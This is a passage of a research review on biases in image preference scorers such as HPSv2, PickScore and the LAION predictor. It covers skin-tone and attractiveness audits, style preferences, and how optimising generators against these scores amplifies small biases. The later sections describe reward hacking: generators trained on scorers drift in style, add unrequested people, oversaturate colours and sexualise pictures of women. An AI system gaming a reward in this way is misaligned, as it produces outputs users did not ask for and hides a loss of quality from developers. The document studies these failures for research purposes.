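Xu tested skin lightness, which is much easier to change in isolation than attractiveness. The audit covered the LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, using 210 real photographs and 54 faces generated by SDXL. Xu made the skin in each picture lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 units on a standard lightness scale, left the other pixels unchanged, and compared each version's score with the original's.

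The LAION predictor and PickScore both gave the original real photograph a score near the top, and the score fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this inverted-U pattern a fidelity preference, meaning that the scorer penalises departures from the original picture and doesn't favour light or dark skin as such.

To check this reading, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The penalty was about the same, at 0.81 times the original for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, with both differences within the margin of error. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as much as altered skin, but PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures. HPSv2 showed no penalty for any of the changes.

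The LAION predictor gives blurred pictures lower scores, which is relevant to Krea's claim that the predictor favours soft textures and blurred backgrounds. But Xu blurred the whole picture, which is different from showing a sharp face with smooth skin in front of a soft background.

Xu also simulated a developer who generates four versions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows how much this changed skin tone compared with a random choice, in degrees on a scale where negative numbers mean darker skin.

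| Scorer | Synthetic faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

The LAION predictor's shift toward dark skin is 26 degrees on synthetic faces, about one step on a six-step scale of skin types, but it disappears on real faces. An audit that used only synthetic faces would have concluded that the predictor strongly prefers dark skin. On real faces, HPSv2's shift reverses and PickScore's shrinks by more than a third.

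Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL renders skin of different tones. That explanation is uncertain because the comparison used versions of the same picture, which should cancel any fixed differences between pictures. The generated faces may have been too bright, so that darkening improved them. They also came from only three scenes and three random seeds, with six skin tones for each combination. The warning about synthetic faces holds whichever explanation is right.

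HPSv2's changes in score are tens of times smaller than the LAION predictor's, but the two scorers use different scales, so the comparison doesn't support Xu's conclusion that HPSv2's changes are negligible. In Mannering and colleagues' experiments, HPSv2.1's scores for one generator's faces had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. If HPSv2 is similar, the directional effect of 0.0022 that Xu found on real faces is about a tenth to a quarter of that spread. This would explain how such a small effect could still shift the selected skin tone by 4.3 degrees.

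Editing body shape can distort a picture enough to spoil the test. Xu stretched or squeezed the torso in 54 generated pictures, and the original again scored highest on three of the four scorers. But scores tended to fall as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and were almost unrelated to measured body width (0.004). Measured width also hardly changed with the stretching, so the test can't show whether the scorers prefer thin or broad bodies.

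Xu uses these cases to derive three conditions for isolating a trait. The trait must be changeable without altering the composition, the change must be reversible and leave no artefacts, and the trait must have a valid continuous measure. Skin lightness meets all three. Attractiveness does badly on the first two, because making a face more attractive means changing its shape, skin and apparent age. People can rate attractiveness on a scale, but their ratings also depend on the photograph.

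### Which of the attractiveness results hold up?

A fidelity preference can't produce the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found with edited faces. Let *d* be the strength of an edit, negative for less attractive and positive for more attractive. A scorer that favours one direction and also penalises any change would follow a curve such as

*change in score = a·d − k·d²*

The fidelity penalty, *k·d²*, lowers the score equally in both directions, so over a symmetric range of edits it can't create a correlation between *d* and the score. It weakens any correlation that does exist by adding variation unrelated to direction. A correlation of 0.64 therefore requires a real directional effect, *a*.

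A preference for attractive faces could explain *a*, but so could the autoencoder producing cleaner pictures when it makes a face more attractive. Mannering and colleagues accept that their edits may alter other aspects of the picture, including its quality. Xu's results show that directional effects on synthetic faces may not transfer to real ones.

The figures for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS therefore need confirmation on real photographs. HPSv2.1's 0.68 is the highest in the study, but it needs particular caution because the closely related HPSv2 reversed direction in Xu's audit. Testing HPSv2.1 on real photographs would be reasonable, since HPSv2's training data included some. PickScore kept the same direction in Xu's audit, which is mildly reassuring, though the audit tested skin lightness, which is a poor guide to how a scorer treats attractiveness.

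The user study doesn't have this problem, because its main comparison was between unedited photographs. HPSv3's correlation of 0.35 doesn't have it either, although photographic quality may have inflated the figure. The results for generators remain valid even if the same preference wouldn't appear in photographs, because they are about generated faces. A user who asks PixArt-α for an unattractive face and gets an attractive one has lost control over the picture, whether HPSv2.1 favours beauty itself or the smooth skin that comes with it.

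The evidence is weakest on whether attractiveness matters separately from youth, femininity and smooth skin. The LASSO result suggests that it does for HPSv3, but nobody has run a similar test on PickScore, HPSv2.1 or MPS. Researchers could separate the effect of attractiveness from that of picture quality by photographing many people under identical conditions, having one group rate their attractiveness, and then blurring or compressing every photograph by several known amounts. They could then measure how much blur or compression cancels a given advantage in attractiveness, both for a preference model and for people choosing between the same photographs.

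## Do preference models favour anime, digital painting and other popular styles?

There is little direct evidence that preference models favour a named style, such as anime, but there is better evidence for simpler preferences. HPSv2 appears to favour bright, vivid and detailed pictures, and HPSv3 favours clean, polished ones. Either preference could help an illustration score higher than a plain photograph. HPSv2's benchmark reports separate average scores for animation, concept art, painting and photography, but these averages can't establish that the model prefers any of these styles.

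### The four style groups in HPSv2's benchmark

Wu and colleagues grouped prompts by their text. They had ChatGPT remove the style words from DiffusionDB's prompts, then asked it to classify the picture each prompt described as "paintings", "anime and cartoon", "real photo", "concept-art" or "others". The photo group uses captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

The group labels therefore describe the prompts rather than the finished pictures. If a prompt in the animation group doesn't mention a style, a generator may produce a photorealistic image. The cleaning also left style words in some prompts. One about a sad Star Wars character kept "digital painting", and another example in the paper still asks for a painting by the illustrator Yoshitaka Amano. When a prompt asks for a digital painting, a high score for one reflects how well it matches the prompt rather than a general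 preference for the style.

The table shows mean scores for seven of the benchmark's 20 generators. The benchmark multiplies HPSv2's raw score by 100.

| Generator | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo | Photo minus animation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 23.34 | 23.08 | 23.27 | 24.50 | +1.16 |
| Latent Diffusion | 25.73 | 25.15 | 25.25 | 26.97 | +1.24 |
| CogView2 | 26.50 | 26.59 | 26.33 | 26.44 | −0.06 |
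| DALL·E 2 | 27.34 | 26.54 | 26.68 | 27.24 | −0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 27.26 | 26.61 | 26.66 | 27.27 | +0.01 |
| Deliberate | 28.13 | 27.46 | 27.45 | 27.62 | −0.51 |
| Realistic Vision | 28.22 | 27.53 | 27.56 | 27.75 | −0.47 |
| Mean of all 20 | 26.75 | 26.28 | 26.32 | 26.88 | +0.13 |

Photography has the highest average score, but that doesn't by itself show that HPSv2 favours photographs. Only nine generators score higher on photo prompts, while eleven score higher on animation prompts, including Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion named for its realism. A fixed bonus for one style would shift the gap between the two scores by the same amount for every generator. The gap ranges from +1.24 to −0.51, so much of it must come from how well each generator handles each group of prompts.

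Animation's lead over the other two groups is more consistent. It scores higher than painting for 18 of the 20 generators, by 0.44 points on average across all 20, and higher than concept art for 18, by an average of 0.48. This could be a style prior, but the groups also use different prompts, and the part of the score that depends only on the prompt could raise every generator's animation score in the same way. Animation prompts may also be easier, for instance if they more often describe a single familiar character and concept-art prompts more often describe a crowded scene.

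### A test that would isolate style

A better test would score the same content in several styles under the same prompt. For "a cat on a rooftop", researchers could produce a photograph, an anime drawing, a digital painting and an oil painting with the same composition. People familiar with each style would rate the pictures in that style, and the researchers would choose versions rated about equally good for their style. They would repeat this for hundreds of subjects, using several generators and some human-made pictures, so that the result didn't depend on how well one generator draws anime.

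Subtracting the photograph's score from the anime drawing's would then cancel the part that depends only on the prompt. Two more prompts, each naming a style, would separate a style prior from how well each image fits the prompt. In this invented example, naming a style changes the difference by 1.5 points, and the second scorer also gives anime a fixed bonus of 0.8.

| Prompt | Anime's lead, scorer without a style prior | Anime's lead, scorer with a style prior |
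|---|---|---|
| "a cat on a rooftop" | 0 | +0.8 |
| "an anime drawing of a cat on a rooftop" | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| "a photograph of a cat on a rooftop" | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The unstyled prompt may not be entirely neutral. Captions that name no medium usually accompany photographs, so a scorer might score a photograph as the better fit. Averaging the results for the two styled prompts reduces this problem, and in the example it recovers the bonus, (2.3 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. If the bonus were larger than 1.5, anime would win even when the user asked for a photograph.

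### Experiments that keep the content similar

*Position* comes closest to this design, but it varies facial expressions instead of styles. It generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the same people look angry, fearful or sad, while trying to keep everything else unchanged. Each scorer then compared the happy and unhappy versions using a prompt that asked for the negative emotion.

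In another experiment, a language model rewrote 300 COCO captions so that each requested two to four traits that people usually consider flaws, such as poor lighting. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt, and the scorers compared the two under the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model had judged which picture fitted that prompt better, and its judgements agreed strongly with those of human raters. The table shows how often each scorer chose the better-fitting picture.

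| Scorer | Unconventional look | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| MPS | 70.6% | – | – | – |
| HPSv2 (2.1 in the first test) | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP and CLIP, which were not trained on people's preferences, recognise the requested look or emotion most reliably. Every preference model does worse than both on unconventional looks, which suggests that preference training causes most of the errors, rather than an inability to understand the prompts. PickScore is affected least, while HPSv3 usually chooses the more conventional picture even when the prompt asks for the unconventional one.

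The emotion results may exaggerate the preference for happy faces. The unhappy pictures were all edited copies of happy originals, so any damage from editing would lower the unhappy pictures' scores. Xu's audit of skin tone showed that some scorers penalise edits in either direction. Starting with unhappy originals and editing them to look happy would test for this. Neither experiment compares anime or digital painting with photography.

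### Light, colour and detail

*Follow-Your-Preference* gives the most specific account of the looks that HPSv2 and PickScore favour. Its researchers had an inpainting model fill each masked picture in 16 ways, used a scorer to find the best and worst results, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. Models trained with HPSv2 produced pictures with bright light, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while those trained with PickScore produced dimmer light, muted colours and simpler compositions.

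These descriptions are based on sample pictures, but the paper's scores give them some support. The table shows results on BrushBench, one of the paper's two test sets.

| Model | Training data chosen by | HPSv2 score | PickScore score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | None (before training) | 27.51 | 22.13 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | None (before training) | 27.48 | 22.33 |
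| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.61 | 22.36 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.53 | 22.34 |

Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score, as one would expect if the two scorers favour opposite looks. But training FLUX.1 Fill on either scorer's choices raised both scores, so the scorers' preferences can't be opposite for every picture.

The two models' starting points may explain this. According to *Follow-Your-Preference*, BrushNet already produces vibrant pictures, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain. Suppose each scorer has a preferred level of vividness, *v\**, and subtracts more points the further a picture is from it:

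*bonus = −k (v − v\*)²*

Suppose, as an invented example, that *v\** is 7 for HPSv2 and 5 for PickScore. Both would reward extra colour in a plain picture at 3, but in a picture at 6, HPSv2 would reward it and PickScore would penalise it. Only a direct measurement of colour could confirm the explanation.

The evidence on PickScore also conflicts. Ma and colleagues used several scorers to choose among four generators. They then repeatedly kept the highest-scoring picture, added noise to it and had the chosen generator redraw it. With PickScore, the resulting pictures had excessively saturated colours, not muted ones. PickScore may have selected a generator that draws saturated pictures, or the repeated redrawing may have increased the saturation. Both papers describe examples, so it is unclear which colours PickScore favours.

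*Position* makes a similar criticism of VisionReward, a scorer that rates separate traits and combines the ratings with a linear formula. It argues that VisionReward gives too much weight to brightness, positive emotion and prominent subjects, and so may penalise good pictures with low saturation, abstract content or a sad mood. This criticism is about the scorer's design and does not measure a preference for any style.

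### How these preferences could favour illustration

A scorer can favour illustration without having learned to recognise it as a style. Suppose part of its score depends on three simple properties:

*bonus = 0.2 × brightness + 0.3 × saturation + 0.2 × detail*

The next table gives invented values for four pictures of the same scene, relative to a plain snapshot. The last column converts the bonus into a predicted chance of beating the snapshot, using the formula for preference models from the first section.

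| Picture | Brightness | Saturation | Detail | Bonus | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain snapshot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Elaborate digital painting | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0.75 | 68% |
| Anime drawing | +1.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Heavily edited photograph | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 63% |

All three vivid pictures, including the edited photograph, score higher than the snapshot. The anime drawing gains less than the digital painting because its large areas of flat colour contain less detail. If HPSv2 has preferences like these, it should favour vivid photographs, and favour elaborate fantasy art more strongly than simple anime. Researchers could test this by increasing the photograph's saturation and reducing the drawing's, then measuring how much the difference between their scores shrinks.

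HPSv2's low input resolution may make such properties more important. It analyses pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to less than a quarter of its width. Film grain, skin texture and fine brushwork largely disappear at that size, while colour, contrast and strong outlines remain. Smooth digital painting therefore loses less than a photograph whose appeal depends on fine texture.

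The LAION predictor seems to have different preferences, since it scores WikiArt's illustrations low and conventional realism high. But the inpainting results suggest that it and HPSv2 agree more when the subject stays the same. On BrushBench, training BrushNet on HPSv2's choices raised its average LAION predictor score from 6.425 to 6.476, while training on the predictor's own choices raised it to 6.477. On EditBench, the score rose from 5.392 to 5.495 with HPSv2's choices and to 5.520 with the predictor's. Both scorers may therefore favour some of the same light, colour or finish, even if they would rank a 19th-century book illustration differently.

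### What real photographs changed in HPSv3

The only photographs in HPSv2's training data were everyday pictures from COCO, which Ma and colleagues describe as low-quality. These photographs were compared with generated images only for prompts about ordinary scenes. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added 57,759 high-quality photographs, described them with vision-language models, and used image generators to make images from those descriptions for comparison. A good photograph could now rank above a polished generated image, so HPSv3 had a better chance of learning that a natural photographic look can be desirable.

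Ma and colleagues chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor, which may have limited this benefit. If they used the LAION predictor, its biases also influenced which photographs HPSv3 learned to score highly.

They also kept an annotated pair for training HPSv3 only if confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95 per cent. If 60 per cent of people preferred an anime drawing to a photograph, that pair would normally have been left out, so HPSv3 learned little from the annotated pairs about styles that divide people. Comparisons taken directly from users of the image generator Midjourney didn't have to meet this threshold, so those users' preferences could have had more influence.

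HPSv3 predicts 76.9 per cent of choices in its own test set, compared with HPSv2's 65.3 per cent. Most of this improvement came from replacing CLIP with a stronger network rather than from the photographs. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model under the same conditions as HPSv3, its accuracy was only 63.5 per cent.

The photographs also didn't make HPSv3 favour every form of photography. When *Position* compared deliberately imperfect photographs with clean generated images, HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompts described the photographs' unusual looks. Based on that difference alone, the predicted share of people choosing the clean image would be 99.7 per cent. The gap was 13.2 points for "analog degradation" and about 8 for intentional blur and extreme exposure. This is good evidence that HPSv3 favours a polished finish, but it doesn't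 show that it prefers digital painting to equally polished photography.

HPSv3 also gives real paintings low scores. *Position* used it to score about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for studying people's individual tastes in art, and the mean score was 5.86. That falls between the scores of two image generators on HPSv3's benchmark, Hunyuan-DiT (8.19) and Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31). The paintings matched their captions well when measured with BLIP, so bad captions probably aren't the cause. But the paintings and the benchmark's generated images have different prompts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between HPSv2's style groups.

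HPSv3's own benchmark sorts prompts by subject, including characters, products and arts, so it can't isolate the effect of style. Nine of the 11 image generators it tests score lower on arts prompts than overall, but the average difference across all 11 is only 0.19 points. On prompts about characters, the 11 generators average 0.76 points above their overall scores. That could be because HPSv3 favours characters, because the generators draw them better, or because those prompts score higher whatever the image shows.

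*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit report of a preference for anime, in a scorer that learned from part of HPSv3's training data. A generator trained for a long time with this scorer drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for photography. The paper shows examples but doesn't count how often this happened. The result may not apply to HPSv3, because this scorer uses an image generator's network instead of HPSv3's vision-language model.

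## What happens when a generator is optimised against these scores?

Optimising a generator against a score can turn a slight preference into something the generator does most of the time. Researchers have reported unrequested people, a drift towards anime, oversaturated colours and more sexualised pictures of women after optimisation with various scorers. They measured only some of these effects, and the style doesn't drift in the same direction in every experiment.

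### Why a small bonus grows

Developers who train a generator with a reward often want it to stay fairly close to the original model. The usual way to do this is to maximise

*average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)*

Here *p₀(x | c)* is the original model's probability of drawing picture *x* for prompt *c*, and *p(x | c)* is the trained model's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved. It is the average of log(*p* / *p₀*) over the trained model's pictures, and it is zero only when the two models are the same. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Combining the two terms gives

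*−β × average of log [ p / (p₀ · e^(r/β)) ]*

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between *p* and a distribution proportional to *p₀ · e^(r/β)*. A divergence can't be negative, so the ideal trained generator is exactly that distribution:

*p(x | c) ∝ p₀(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)*

Suppose the scorer adds a fixed bonus δ to any scene that includes a person, and scenes with and without people otherwise have the same distribution of scores. Training then multiplies the odds that a scene includes a person by exp(δ/β). If the original model puts people in 5 per cent of its scenes, that share rises to 28 per cent at δ/β = 2 and 74 per cent at δ/β = 4.

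| Original share of scenes with a person | δ/β = 1 | δ/β = 2 | δ/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Even a small bonus has a large effect if β is much smaller than the bonus. If 60 per cent of people prefer a scene with a person in it, a preference model that learns this correctly gives such scenes a bonus of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the share of scenes with people would grow from 5 per cent to about 75 per cent, although four in ten people prefer the scene without a person.

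Some training methods also rescale the rewards. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, give the formula that converts each picture's reward into an "advantage":

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely. In a group of 18 equally good pictures, only one of which shows a person, that picture's advantage is √17, or about 4.1, whether the bonus for a person is 0.5 or 0.005. Real pictures differ in quality, so a tiny bonus usually makes little difference. But if a generator already draws all 18 about equally well, the scorer's small preferences determine most of what the generator learns next.

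If training rewards each picture separately and applies no penalty, the ideal generator would respond to each prompt with only the kind of picture that has the highest average reward, however small its lead. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) derives this result.

Choosing among finished pictures can change the output less, because the developer can select only from what the generator has drawn. If 5 per cent of the generator's pictures include a person, keeping the best of four can raise that share to at most 19 per cent, and keeping the best of 16 can raise it to at most 56 per cent.

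### Early fine-tuning and the loss of variety

By 2023 researchers were using the LAION predictor to train generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the rewards for DDPO, a method that Black, Janner and colleagues published in 2023. DDPO treats the removal of noise as a series of decisions and makes those that led to high scores more likely. DRaFT, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues published the same year, instead calculates how each change to the generator's weights would affect the score. Its rewards included HPSv2 and PickScore.

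According to Hong and colleagues, the DRaFT researchers reported that fine-tuned generators sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. A later paper suggested that methods like DRaFT are more vulnerable to reward hacking because they follow the scorer's gradients. But newer reinforcement-learning methods that don't use those gradients can also narrow the range of images a generator produces.

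In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this loss of variety "preference mode collapse". They show that generators trained with HPSv2.1 as the reward produce similar faces, styles, layouts and lighting for varied prompts. To measure this, they wrote 3,200 prompts that specify an identity, style, layout or tone, with 800 for each property. A generator that draws everything in one style would therefore fail to follow explicit requests, which is worse than having a narrow default for vague prompts.

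In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for minimalism but the generator drew an oily, over-rendered picture, which HPSv2.1 scored high and a person scored low. When they added "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt, HPSv2.1 scored the picture lower. HPSv2.1 therefore seems able to detect gloss, but may not penalise it enough unless the prompt explicitly asks for realism.

### What Hong and colleagues measured with HPSv2

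Hong and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, on the same prompts with different rewards. They tracked several scores over about 3,000 training steps. When HPSv2 was the reward, the HPSv2 and LAION predictor scores rose, but the pictures scored lower on containing the right objects and matching their prompts. The scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

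PickScore did not rise consistently during this training. Like HPSv2, it was trained on people's choices, so it should have risen if the pictures were becoming more appealing in general. HPSv2's higher score therefore probably reflects that model's biases to a large extent. The pictures had vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours, which agrees with what *Follow-Your-Preference* found when HPSv2 was used to choose the training examples.

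Training with an object detector as the reward produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, so the vivid colours probably come from HPSv2. Other faults appeared under every reward, including duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. These faults are not evidence of a preference in HPSv2, but HPSv2 does little to prevent them. In 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without, HPSv2 scored the better picture higher 53 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for ImageReward (counting ties as half) and 42 per cent for the LAION predictor.

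### Unrequested people and a drift towards anime

The most direct evidence on people and anime drawings, which Hong and colleagues' measures don't count, comes from the experiment in which Liu and colleagues saw a generator drift towards anime. They used their own scorer, DiNa-LRM, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a fast version of GRPO that adjusts only the first three denoising steps. Each training step used 576 pictures, 18 for each of 32 prompts.

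PickScore was kept out of the training as an independent check. At first it rose together with DiNa-LRM's score. Later it levelled off or fell, while DiNa-LRM's score reached a plateau or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator had drifted towards anime and was sometimes adding human figures that the prompts didn't ask for.

Liu and colleagues attribute the added people to their scorer, which they noticed tends to give higher scores to pictures with people. This would be a subject prior like δ in the formula. But the evidence for the added people is also limited to examples, so the size of the bonus and its growth are unknown.

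Adding a person the prompt didn't mention can be a legitimate creative choice. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) gives the example of adding a woman or flowers when the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. A few added figures are therefore weak evidence of reward hacking. A steady rise during training in how often they appear for the same prompts would be better evidence.

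Ban and colleagues also saw the opposite change in style, a tendency towards excessive photorealism even for prompts that explicitly asked for a cartoon. This is a clearer failure than the drift towards anime, because those prompts had ruled photorealism out. Ban and colleagues used PickScore and a new scorer as rewards, the latter trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard. The two projects used different scorers and generators, and either could explain why the pictures drifted in opposite directions.

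### More sexualised pictures of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues provide the best measurements of how optimisation changes content. They optimised the starting noise and left the generator's weights unchanged. Their prompts combined two genders with six racial or ethnic groups and 35 activities or objects, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The researchers used three fast generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) and 100 optimisation steps per picture.

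An automatic classifier sorted pictures into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, from neutral to high, and the researchers counted every level above neutral as "not safe for work" (NSFW). Optimising the generator with PickScore as the reward raised the share of NSFW pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper gives these figures as "19%" and "7%", but they are percentage points because its formula counts each picture as 0 or 1 and averages the change after optimisation. If 10 in every 100 pictures of women were NSFW at the start, a rise of 19 percentage points would bring the number to 29, while a relative increase of 19 per cent would bring it to about 12.

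The NSFW count includes mild cases, and the classifier might flag women's bodies more readily than men's. The researchers therefore also measured the share of each visible person, excluding the face, that was bare skin. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some of the example pictures, clothes disappear and poses become sexual as optimisation continues.

The prompts specified the person's gender but not their clothes, so PickScore could affect what the person wore without contradicting the prompt. It may have learned to favour sexualised pictures of women from Pick-a-Pic, where users chose some pictures of this kind. PickScore increased the NSFW rate more than any other reward tested, but ImageReward and the LAION predictor also increased it more for women than for men when the generator was SD-Turbo.

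### The reward, the original model and the length of training

Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed a reward to check whether it causes changes in the race of the people pictured. They first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned neither race nor gender. When they raised the HPSv2 score, 89.2 per cent of the pictures of non-white people changed to pictures of white people, according to their classifier. The figure was 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP.

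Lowering the score instead left the people mostly non-white. If optimisation had only returned unusual pictures to the generator's default, lowering the score should also have produced more white people. The reward therefore probably caused much of the change. CLIP's figure suggests that some of this tendency exists even without training on people's preferences. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier compares CLIP embeddings and could mistake a change in lighting for a change in race.

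The effect depends on the original generator because the formula multiplies that generator's probabilities. A bonus that raises the share of images with people from 5 to 74 per cent would raise it from 0.1 to only 5 per cent in a generator that almost never adds people. The sexualisation results also varied by generator. PickScore's largest increase in the NSFW rate was 25 percentage points, with PixArt-α.

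Hong and colleagues' results for two sizes of Janus-Pro show that the same reward can help one generator and harm another. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated pictures made for the WISE benchmark.

| Model | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, trained with HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
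| Janus-Pro-7B, trained with HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

Training improved all three ratings of the smaller model. It made the larger model's pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. One possible reason is that the smaller model's pictures had many faults that HPSv2 penalises, so raising the score also improved the pictures. The larger model had fewer of these faults, so more of its gain may have come from colour and polish. If this is right, a scorer's preferences for certain subjects and styles will matter more as generators improve.

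In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the scorer and the generator share an underlying network. A tendency in that network towards people or illustration could have affected both the scores and the pictures, and the examples can't separate these two effects.

Longer training gives a preference more time to grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that each training step multiplies by 1.005 the odds that a picture shows a person. If 5 per cent of pictures showed a person at the start, 8 per cent would after 100 steps, 28 per cent after 400 and 72 per cent after 780. A developer who looked at the pictures early on might notice nothing wrong. Mannering and colleagues saw similar gradual growth in fine-tuning, as faces became more attractive over three rounds.

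Ban and colleagues found a similar pattern for picture quality. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, against PickScore and separately against their Arena scorer. In both cases the reward kept rising, but actual quality soon levelled off and then fell.

Penalising the generator for diverging from the original model limits this drift, but also limits the gain in reward. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward. The average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one, about an eighth as large an increase.

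The generator trained without a penalty also did worse than the original when human evaluators compared image quality. Yet its 1.12-point lead on PickScore predicts that people would choose its picture 75 per cent of the time. Both results can be true, because the evaluators' quality rating covered distortions and fidelity, while PickScore predicts overall preference. But a developer who looked only at PickScore would have missed the loss of quality.

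The number of training steps doesn't reliably predict when such problems will start, because a step can involve very different amounts of training. A step in Liu and colleagues' work used 576 pictures to change the whole generator, while each of the 100 steps in Abdel Magid and colleagues' work changed only the noise behind a single picture. Liu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiNa-LRM for 150 steps using ReFL, and saw no obvious reward hacking. That run was shorter and used a different method, so it doesn't show that 150 steps are safe.

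## Are these preferences errors, or a fair record of what people like?

These preferences can be either, depending on how someone uses the score. People largely agree about which faces are attractive, so a model of average preference should give those faces higher scores. But the same score misleads a developer who treats it as a measure of how well a picture is made, and it is the wrong measure for a user who asked for something else. Even *Position*, which objects to the aim of training generators towards one general taste, accepts that the scorers do what their developers intended.

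### How much taste do people share?

The case for a fair record rests on experiments about shared taste. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared preferences for faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors and interiors, and artworks, with different participants for each kind of picture. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing the pictures were in one task and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on screen in another. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

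*The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives figures for this experiment and for an earlier one from *Beauty and the beholder* (Vessel and Rubin, 2010).

| Experiment | Kind of picture | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Faces | 66% |
| 2018 | Natural landscapes | 29% |
| 2018 | Architecture | 12% |
| 2018 | Visual art | 8% |
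| 2010 | Real-world scenes | 46% |
| 2010 | Abstract images | 20% |

The 2010 figures are based on correlations between pairs of participants, so 46 per cent doesn't mean that 46 per cent of people agreed. The 2018 figures probably have the same basis.

In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. People agreed with each other significantly more about landscapes, but their judgements were equally reliable for both, so the disagreement about buildings reflects real differences in taste rather than careless answers. Still, the level of agreement for landscapes is much closer to that for architecture than to that for faces, so shared taste justifies a scorer's preferences among faces much better than its preferences among landscapes.

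People can also agree on how to rank faces without liking faces more than spanners. These experiments therefore support a scorer that ranks attractive faces above unattractive ones, but provide little support for one that ranks portraits above photographs of tools.

*Cognitive control and unusual decisions about beauty* cites several experiments in which people without art training preferred pictures of recognisable things to abstract ones, and a study in hospital waiting rooms in which most patients preferred looking at landscape paintings. A scorer that favours landscapes may therefore be recording a real preference. But the patients may have wanted something calming to look at, which doesn't make a landscape a better picture.

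### What could a perfect average predict?

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how much of people's taste is personal. They asked 95 women to rate 100 male faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for liking, and to rate them all again a week later. The second session allowed the researchers to separate lasting preferences from random variation. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and for them the researchers calculated

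*personal share = V(personal) / (V(personal) + V(shared))*

V(shared) is the variance of the pictures' average ratings, and V(personal) is the variance of each woman's lasting departures from those averages. The personal share was 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179), or 36 per cent, for faces, and 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74 per cent, for abstract artworks. Pacific Standard's *Beauty Is, Mostly, in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an analysis by psychologists Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli that puts the personal share for faces higher, at about half.

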